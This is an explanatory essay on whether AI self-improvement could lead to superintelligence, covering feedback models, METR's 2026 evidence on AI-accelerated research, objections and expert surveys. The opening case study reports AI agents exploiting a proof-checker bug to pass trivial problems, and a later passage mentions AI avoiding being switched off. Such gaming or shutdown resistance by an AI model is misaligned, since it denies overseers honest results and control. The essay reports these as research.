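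In one case study, AI agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. If developers had trained the next model on whatever passed that checker, they would have rewarded cheating instead of mathematics.

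To support amplification, Chalmers assumes that the ability to design intelligent systems increases in proportion to intelligence. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, fifty generations multiply intelligence by 117. The premise fails if the gains shrink, as in the series whose total gain never exceeds 20 per cent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the strictest theoretical version of self-improvement, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. This is safe but demanding, because the machine may be unable to find a proof for a useful change.

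### Speed, copying and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, perhaps in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees. Once human-level machines exist, making them faster or more numerous might require no new insight.

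Chips are already much faster than neurons. A machine that thought a hundred times as fast as a person would get through five years of thought in about eighteen days. But it couldn't speed up a chemical reaction or a clinical trial, so the benefit would be greatest in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers spend most of their time thinking.

Copying might matter even more. Raising and training a researcher takes more than two decades, whereas engineers can copy a program with everything it has learned. Genewein and colleagues note that sustaining Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A company could start 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking chips away from other work, or within weeks by installing more.

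How much the copies would achieve depends on the task. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet, although he said he had never put so much effort into a game. The team's size made it much stronger than its typical member, but not as strong as the best player. The experiments on creativity suggest that copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether copies given different instructions can benefit from specialising, as people do.

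Groups of AI systems would have some advantages over groups of people. In a large company, information reaches the top through layers of managers who summarise it, but an artificial chief executive could talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to a superintelligence. This is plausible for work that can be divided into parts, such as searching a huge program for errors, but less plausible for a problem that depends on one idea that none of the systems can have.

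### Four routes beyond the human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which developers could pursue at the same time:

- **Scaling.** Developers keep increasing computing power, model size and data.
- **New methods.** Researchers find a better design or way of learning, which is almost impossible to predict.
- **Groups.** Many human-level systems form organisations or markets that can do more than any member.
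- **Recursive improvement.** AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

Only scaling has a track record to extrapolate from. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on computing power grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of the same computing power. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by 100,000. Nobody knows how much capability this would add, and high-quality text for training may run out later this decade.

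Recursive improvement can work in three ways, which Genewein and colleagues compare to forms of human evolution. AI systems can improve the code and chips of their successors, which resembles genetic change. They can also produce data, proofs and tools that later systems learn from, which resembles culture. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go through better data alone, without a change in its design. Finally, AI systems can divide up work and use the time saved to specialise further.

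If machines can't form fundamentally new concepts, each system might stay near the human level, though a large group could still outdo human organisations. Genewein and colleagues ask what a language model could have discovered if its training data had contained only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would have reached general relativity, because it would have lacked concepts such as universal gravitation. The thought experiment doesn't establish a limit on machines, however, because no person of that time could have reached general relativity either. People needed more than two centuries of experiments and mathematics after Newton to get there.

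### A model of the feedback

Recursive improvement could speed up because better AI systems do more research, or it could fade if each further improvement requires more research than the last.

Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, and that a system that is twice as capable does twice as much research in a month. Let $r$ be the number of times capability doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of capability then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. But the systems doing the research are now twice as productive, so the time it takes is

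$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three go as follows:

| $r$ | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for the next three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 24, 48 and 96 months |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months |

Growth speeds up when $r$ exceeds 1 and slows down when it is below 1. With $r = 2$, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. No physical process can double infinitely many times, and Genewein and colleagues expect growth to level off long before then. Where it levels off matters more than the infinity, since ten doublings would already multiply capability by about a thousand.

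A value below 1 means only that feedback can't keep accelerating progress by itself. It doesn't rule out superintelligence, because progress in the model still continues without limit, and people can speed it up by buying more chips.

### Estimates of r

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate $r$ from past growth rates. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, $r$ is the growth rate of the first divided by that of the second. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, meaning that a given level of performance needs a third as much computing power. The number of staff and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled, so

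$$r \approx \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1.$$

This is exactly on the borderline, and the inputs are very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. If research effort grew at the same rate as before, $r$ would then be about 2.1. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range for $r$ of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. In the model above, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last if $r$ were 0.4, and 0.6 times as long if $r$ were 3.6.

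Past growth may also be a poor guide to growth after automation, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power increased together. If AI systems suddenly supplied a thousand times as much research labour without a similar increase in chips, some of that labour might be of no use.

### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers use much of their computing power for experiments. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10 per cent. Suppose a project takes ten days, six for thinking and programming and four for running experiments. Infinitely fast researchers would still need four days for the experiments, so they would finish the project only 2.5 times as fast. To finish sooner, they would need more chips or better judgement about which experiments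 to run.

Economists have tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power for experiments, but the results are inconclusive. How well it can also depends on how good the artificial researchers are. A beginner may run fifty experiments to learn what an expert could have predicted, so more capable systems might need fewer experiments for each discovery.

Another limit arises if better algorithms only help at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability is

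$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is the computing power used for training. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Further increases in $A$ add nothing until the company has more computing power. The real relationship is probably less severe, but there is evidence that algorithmic progress has depended partly on scale.

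Feedback can also produce a temporary spurt. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed to 55 per cent of the original amount. Even if that part needed no computing power at all, the total would fall only to 50 per cent. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall, unless AI also began to improve the other part.

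Money may relax some of these limits, because more capable systems bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic feedback to be slower, since it requires building factories, data centres and power stations. In the United States, local opposition helped stop at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Objections to an explosion

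The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its advocates haven't given strong enough evidence for it. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, as they have in other fields, and individual slow steps to delay the whole process. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. For example, chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly constant rate while their computing power grew exponentially.

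The point about ideas is well supported and corresponds to a low value of $r$. The chess example is weaker because it depends on the scale used to measure skill. A player with a 400-point rating lead can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as much. Steady growth in rating is therefore exponential growth in that ratio. The feedback model depends on how much additional research a better system does, which chess ratings don't measure.

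In 2014 the technologist Ramez Naam argued that designing a mind may become much harder as the mind becomes more intelligent. Suppose the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, and a team builds a machine twice as intelligent as itself. In the same amount of time, that machine can build one only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as itself. The next improvement is a factor of about 1.2, and the series never exceeds four times the original team's intelligence. But this calculation assumes that each designer has a fixed amount of time and starts from scratch. If designers can keep working and use earlier results, the same squared difficulty gives $r = 0.5$, so progress slows but doesn't stop.

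Naam also pointed out that a chip company already consists of thousands of people who use computers to design better computers, and no explosion has followed. This is good evidence that feedback alone is not enough to cause one. It is weaker evidence about fully automated research, because faster computers did not give chip companies more engineers, whereas better AI systems would supply more of the labour needed to improve AI.

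François Chollet argued in 2017 that intelligence depends on the situation. A human brain achieves little without a body, a culture and tools, so a better brain alone would not achieve much more. People with exceptionally high IQs don't usually have equally exceptional achievements. Science already improves itself, because its discoveries lead to better instruments, yet Chollet thinks it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while using exponentially more resources.

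This is a strong objection to the idea that a lone program could become superintelligent overnight. It is weaker against AI systems inside a large company, which already have access to the scientific literature, software tools and experiments. Chollet's observation about science is relevant to them too, but the number of artificial scientists might grow faster than the number of human ones, which grows slowly.

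### Evidence from 2026

In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the whole loop at AI companies. With $r$ at about 1, the feedback sustains itself if better algorithms raise research effort in at least the same proportion. They split this into two parts, using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score. If each point raises research productivity by a proportion $e$, the condition is

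$$1 \times e \times 6.5 > 1,$$

so $e$ has to be at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since $1.09^{16}$ is about 4. The strength of the loop is then about $0.09 \times 6.5 = 0.6$, well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker.

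They call the calculation very rough, and its conclusion could easily change with different inputs. If algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold each year and $r$ is 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and even 9 per cent would exceed it. The gain per point has probably also been rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the current value.

METR published more direct evidence on 5 November, after an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. thezvi quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

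METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would have reached only about 1.2 times the old pace. Most of the help came from AI that assisted researchers, and less came from AI working fully autonomously.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. Even if correct, they would be consistent with a doubling for the company as a whole, because if AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would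 take about half as long.

METR's estimate has other weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said that publishing the details might help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

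METR's findings are compatible with those of Cunningham, who also works there, and his colleagues, who call acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without any growth in staff, chips and other outside inputs. METR studied a company whose computing power was still growing, though no faster than before. AI can double the pace of such a company even if the feedback would fade once its other resources stopped growing. But one would also expect a doubling if the feedback were approaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and METR had data on newer models. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, although its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

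### What each objection would block

If an objection to human-level machines is correct, its consequences for superintelligence depend on what it rules out. The table assumes that each objection is correct, whether or not the evidence supports it.

| Objection | What it would block | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Nonphysical parts of the mind affect behaviour, and nobody can reproduce them | All superintelligence, if general ability depends on those parts | Machines that outdo people in particular fields |
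| Human thought is not computable (Lucas, Penrose) | Some routes: digital computers that match people at everything | Devices that use the same physical processes as brains, and computers that are better at nearly everything |
| Running a program is not enough for understanding (Searle) | Nothing, if performance is the standard | Every route |
| No feasible method can learn human behaviour from examples (van Rooij and colleagues) | Some routes: training machines to imitate people | Emulation, and learning from results instead of human examples |
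| Nobody can ever build an adequate model of human intelligence (Landgrebe and Smith) | All superintelligence on computers, if a machine must model a brain | Machines that do the same work in other ways, if that premise is false |
| Nobody can build such a model with today's mathematics | An early date, if a machine must model a brain | Every route, after a mathematical advance |
| Intelligence requires a body or unwritten know-how | Some routes: systems that learn only from text | Robots, simulated bodies and emulation |
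| The brain's abilities depend on chemistry inside its cells | Some routes: emulation, for a long time | Trained systems that work differently |
| Evolution needed enormous luck to produce intelligence | Perhaps an early date | Every route |
| Language models can't transform a field | Some routes: quality superintelligence from larger language models alone | New methods, and faster or more numerous systems for other problems |
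| Today's systems learn inefficiently and can't store long-term memories | An early date | Every route, once someone solves these problems |
| "Human-level" has no fixed meaning (Majumdar) | Nothing | Every route, judged on stated tasks |

Few of these objections would block superintelligence entirely. The objection from nonphysical causes would, but there is little evidence for it. Landgrebe and Smith's objection would block it for computers, but only on two premises they haven't established. The best-supported objections, about the memory and learning of current systems, affect only when superintelligence would arrive.

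The reverse inference also fails. If every objection in the table is wrong, human-level machines are possible, but $r$ might still be low and progress beyond human level slow. Someone can consistently believe that machines will match people and that no intelligence explosion will follow.

### Superhuman at research, below human elsewhere

A machine that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains must have passed the human level in each of them, though not necessarily at the same time. Machines might far surpass people at AI research while remaining worse at household repairs or at remembering last week's conversation, and then help remove those weaknesses. In that case, there might never be a period when machines were roughly human-level.

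Chalmers gives a more general version of his argument that does not assume machines match humans in every ability. It replaces intelligence with any ability that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it. The ability to do AI research might be one. If so, there would be an explosion in that ability, and other abilities would grow too if they are closely enough connected with it.

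AI research also suits current systems because it consists largely of programming and mathematics, and researchers can often measure whether a change has helped. According to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. AI could also speed up research substantially before automating all of it, a possibility that METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report in May partly for overlooking.

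But research also requires judgement about which questions are worth asking and which results to trust. In July, researchers rejected the Claude Opus 4.8 agents' results, which suggests that current systems may still lack some of this judgement. If people have to supply it, they limit the pace of research, and adding more agents may only give them more work to review.

An intelligence explosion could also be limited to a few abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that make AI useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the first kind. Machines might therefore become superhuman at programming and mathematics while making slow progress at work that is hard to check, such as running a hospital. Such machines would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, though they could still transform the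 fields they were good at.

Whether narrow progress would spread depends on what the machines discovered. A faster way to run existing models would make them cheaper but no better at learning a new job. If the machines found an algorithm that learned from a few examples and kept what it learned, that would remove two of the main weaknesses of current systems. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a discovery possible. It could quickly turn a narrow acceleration into a broad one.

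## What experts expect, and how belief in feasibility shapes it

Few AI researchers say human-level machines are impossible. Researchers disagree much more about when such machines will arrive, whether current methods are enough to build them, and how soon superintelligence would follow.

### Expected dates

Since 2016, Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the respondents answered in December 2024.

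The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2042. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

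To produce a combined forecast, Grace and her colleagues ask each person for three pairs of a year and a probability. They fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The average can also be 50 per cent when nobody thinks the chances are even, as it would be if half of the respondents gave a 90 per cent chance by 2042 and the other half gave 10 per cent.

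The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts for AGI, here meaning a machine better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047.

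Some specialists expect human-level machines much sooner. After METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts. thezvi quotes its members as saying that an AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Before the report, one of them, Eli Lifland, had a median date of about 2030 for such an AI. The members also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts use newer evidence than the AI Impacts survey, but they rely heavily on METR's estimate, which METR considers very uncertain. thezvi thinks an AI able to take over AI research is slightly less likely than not to arrive in 2027.

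### How much the wording matters

Grace and her colleagues also ask when machines will be able to do every human *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In the latest survey, the 50 per cent date for occupations was 2098, 56 years after the date for tasks. In 2023 the gap was 69 years. Yet occupations seem to consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job.

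Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Some respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Before they answer the question about all occupations, respondents also consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem further away. In 2023 the jobs they named were most often in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced especially fast.

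The format of the question also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents name the year by which a milestone will reach a given probability, and the other half give its probability by a given year. In 2023 the first group's answers put human-level performance at all tasks 17 years away, and the second group's 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the published date weights them equally.

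These effects are much larger than the five-year change between the last two surveys. Because Grace and her colleagues repeat nearly identical questions, the trend towards earlier dates is more informative than any single date. Comparing different surveys is riskier. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2040 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016), almost the same as the latest AI Impacts date. But Müller and Bostrom set a much lower standard and asked different people, so the similar dates don't show that experts have learned nothing in twelve years.

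### Who answers

For the latest survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in 2023. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarised the earlier results, and a reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey.

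In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress" and that her team pays people to take part. About 95 per cent of people who answered a question in 2023 completed the survey. People who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5 per cent. This is good evidence that the figure didn't come from people already very worried about AI, but weaker evidence about the forecast dates.

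The sample may underrepresent optimists about current methods. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge told AFP that people who are very optimistic about today's techniques are more likely to join those companies. Surveys of academics may therefore miss the people who know the newest systems best, though they also have a financial interest in the systems' success.

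Past forecasts about AI were too cautious about mathematics, though they may not have been too cautious about other work, such as plumbing or management. In 2023 respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, with an expert guiding it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AI only a 30 per cent chance of solving one of these problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 81 per cent. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

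### How many say "never"

Only some surveys let people say that human-level machines will never exist:

| Survey | What respondents rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth conference, 2006 | Machines will ever simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" as well as learning | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | The chance of machines that can do most professions will ever reach 10% | 1.2% |
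| | It will ever reach 50% | 4.1% |
| | It will ever reach 90% | 16.5% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | AGI is achievable | 3.9% |

The fall from 41 per cent to about 4 per cent does not show that experts changed their minds, because the questions were different. People at the 2006 conference, including many prominent AI researchers, were asked about every aspect of human intelligence, which some may have taken to include emotion or consciousness. Müller and Bostrom asked only about doing jobs. They also count separately the people who would never be 90 per cent sure. Someone who gives a probability of 80 per cent still accepts that human-level machines are possible.

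Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their average dates. This makes little difference to the dates for a 50 per cent chance of human-level machines, where only seven people answered "never". For a 90 per cent chance, 28 did, and counting them as later than any date would move the median from the middle of the 142 dates given to about the 60th percentile. Some respondents also gave inconsistent answers. About 30 ticked a box saying that no method will ever contribute to human-level machines, yet all but seven of the respondents named a year by which such machines would be at least as likely as not.

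The AI Impacts forecasts can't show how many people think human-level machines will never exist. Grace and colleagues fit each person's answers with a curve that eventually reaches 100 per cent, so the combined forecast is built on the assumption that the machines will arrive at some point.

The Cybernews poll covered only 103 researchers, so the 3.9 per cent who think AGI is impossible are four people. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the true share could easily be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent. People who think AGI is impossible might also be less willing to answer questions about it. If they were half as likely as others to respond, 4 per cent of the answers would correspond to about 8 per cent of researchers. For the true share to be half, they would have to be 24 times less likely to respond.

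### Doubts about current methods

Far more researchers doubt that current methods are enough. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun and others cite such doubts to argue against claims that AGI is close.

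The AAAI result concerns only the third reading of "achievable", which is possibility with current methods. Someone can agree with the majority and still expect AGI within ten years if they expect researchers to find a new method. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. In 2025, some people may have taken it to mean larger language models trained on more text, while others may have included training models to reason by rewarding correct answers.

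According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4 per cent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2 per cent thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4 per cent thought they were enough. But 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, which would mean that current methods had produced it. At least three people therefore said that AGI exists without saying that current methods are enough to build it. They may have answered quickly, or understood a term differently from one question to the next.

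### Superintelligence, given human-level machines

Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to assume that human-level machines will exist at some point. They then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, or within thirty. The median answers were 10 and 75 per cent. They differed considerably between the four groups:

| Group | Responses | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
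|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

People from the AGI conferences supplied 42 per cent of the responses and were the most confident that superintelligence would follow. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the events the first two groups attended, which probably helps explain why so many people in those groups replied. Giving the four groups equal weight would lower the thirty-year figure to about 64 per cent. Even the most-cited authors gave superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving within thirty years of human-level machines, but all four groups thought it unlikely within two years.

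In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents estimated the chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase after human-level machines arrived. The median estimates were 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. Progress might speed up without any machine being much cleverer than a person, so these are not estimates of the chance of superintelligence. Respondents were less convinced by the argument for an intelligence explosion. Half thought it unlikely to be broadly correct, 21 per cent thought the chances about even, and 29 per cent thought it likely.

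Cybernews asked people when superintelligence would arrive, without telling them to assume that machines had already reached human level. About 6 per cent said that superintelligence already exists, 21 per cent expected it in six to ten years, and 13 per cent thought it might take more than 25 years. These answers therefore don't separate doubts about reaching human level from doubts about what would happen afterwards.

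### How much depends on the first step

The probability of superintelligence depends on both steps. Let $H$ mean that machines reach the human level by 2100, and let $S$ mean that there is superintelligence by then. The probability of superintelligence is

$$P(S) = P(H)\,P(S \mid H) + P(\text{not } H)\,P(S \mid \text{not } H).$$

The last term covers superintelligence without human-level machines, which is possible only under some definitions. Under Müller and Bostrom's it is impossible, because a machine that greatly surpasses everyone in most professions can also do those jobs as well as a typical person. But if "human-level" means doing *every* task, as in the AI Impacts surveys, a machine could greatly exceed people in nearly every field and still fall short because of one lasting weakness.

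Suppose the chance of superintelligence without human-level machines is 5 per cent. The table shows the total chance of superintelligence for different views about the two steps.

| Chance of human-level machines | If superintelligence follows with a chance of 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| 50% | 8% | 33% | 48% |
| 80% | 9% | 49% | 73% |
| 95% | 10% | 57% | 86% |

In the middle column, raising the chance of human-level machines from 5 to 95 per cent raises the chance of superintelligence from 8 to 57 per cent. Someone who thinks human-level machines are almost impossible should think superintelligence unlikely, whatever they think about the second step. But people who give the first step a chance of between 80 and 95 per cent can still disagree widely, because differences within that range change the chance of superintelligence by at most 13 points, while their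 view of the second step can change it by more than 70.

It would be a mistake to fill in the formula with figures from different surveys. For example, multiplying the Forecasting Research Institute's 80 per cent by Müller and Bostrom's 75 per cent gives 60 per cent, but that isn't the chance experts see of superintelligence by 2100. The two groups used different definitions of human-level machines and answered more than a decade apart. The thirty-year period in the second figure could also extend past 2100, since it would end in 2125 if AGI arrived in 2095.

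Even within a single survey, multiplying the median chances of two steps doesn't generally give the median chance of both. Suppose one person gives the two steps chances of 90 and 10 per cent, another gives 50 and 50, and a third gives 10 and 90. The median for each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying those medians gives 25 per cent. But multiplying each person's own estimates gives 9, 25 and 9 per cent, so the median result is 9 per cent.

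The safest way to combine the two median answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey is to suppose that one person gave both. That person would see a 50 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2040 and a 75 per cent chance of superintelligence within thirty years of their arrival. If the second chance doesn't depend on when the machines arrive, this person should give superintelligence at least a $0.5 \times 0.75 = 37.5$ per cent chance by 2070. The chance could be higher, because human-level machines that arrived after 2040 might also lead to superintelligence by 2070.

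### Why experts disagree about the danger

In the Cybernews poll, more than a third of respondents did not call it even somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Very few respondents called AGI impossible, and only 2.9 per cent said that AI systems would never improve themselves with little human help. Most of those who doubted the risk must therefore have a reason other than thinking the technology impossible, such as thinking that the danger is further off or that people will be able to control the systems.

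*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) reports a study in which 22 people, half of them very concerned about AI and half sceptical, spent several weeks discussing their reasons. Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent, about 170 times lower. If the two groups had disagreed only about whether powerful AI was possible, the sceptics would have had to think it about 170 times less likely than the concerned group did. For example, if the concerned group put it at 90 per cent, the sceptics would have had to put it at about half a per cent.

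The sceptics did not seem to hold such an extreme view. They gave a median chance of 30 per cent that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40 per cent for the concerned group. So the two groups disagreed far more about this century than about the long run. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and in the institute's 2026 survey superforecasters did not expect AGI later than the experts did. This makes it more likely that speed and control explain the gap, although the study was small and the later survey may have involved different people.

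Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He found that they fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people more concerned, or because concerned people are more likely to read about them.

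Low concern about superintelligence can also reflect greater concern about something else. Portfolio mentions another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry in response to an open-ended question. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. These results are compatible because the first group could name only their main worry. Someone can think AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in 2060 and still worry more about false information now. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

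Doubts about feasibility still matter indirectly. A researcher who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough will usually expect it later, and so may expect people to have more time to make it safe. Kristian Kersting, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that computers would take a long time to match human intelligence, if they ever did. He said he could understand fears about losing control but was far more worried about discrimination by existing systems.

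### Feasibility in public positions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Such a ban would make little sense if superintelligence were impossible, but people who think it is unlikely or far off can still support the ban if they think the chance is high enough to justify one.

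In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with a similar aim, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would also pause advanced AI development until there are federal safety rules. The downside of this pause depends much more on timing. If superintelligence is fifty years away, the pause might delay useful systems long before it prevented anything dangerous.

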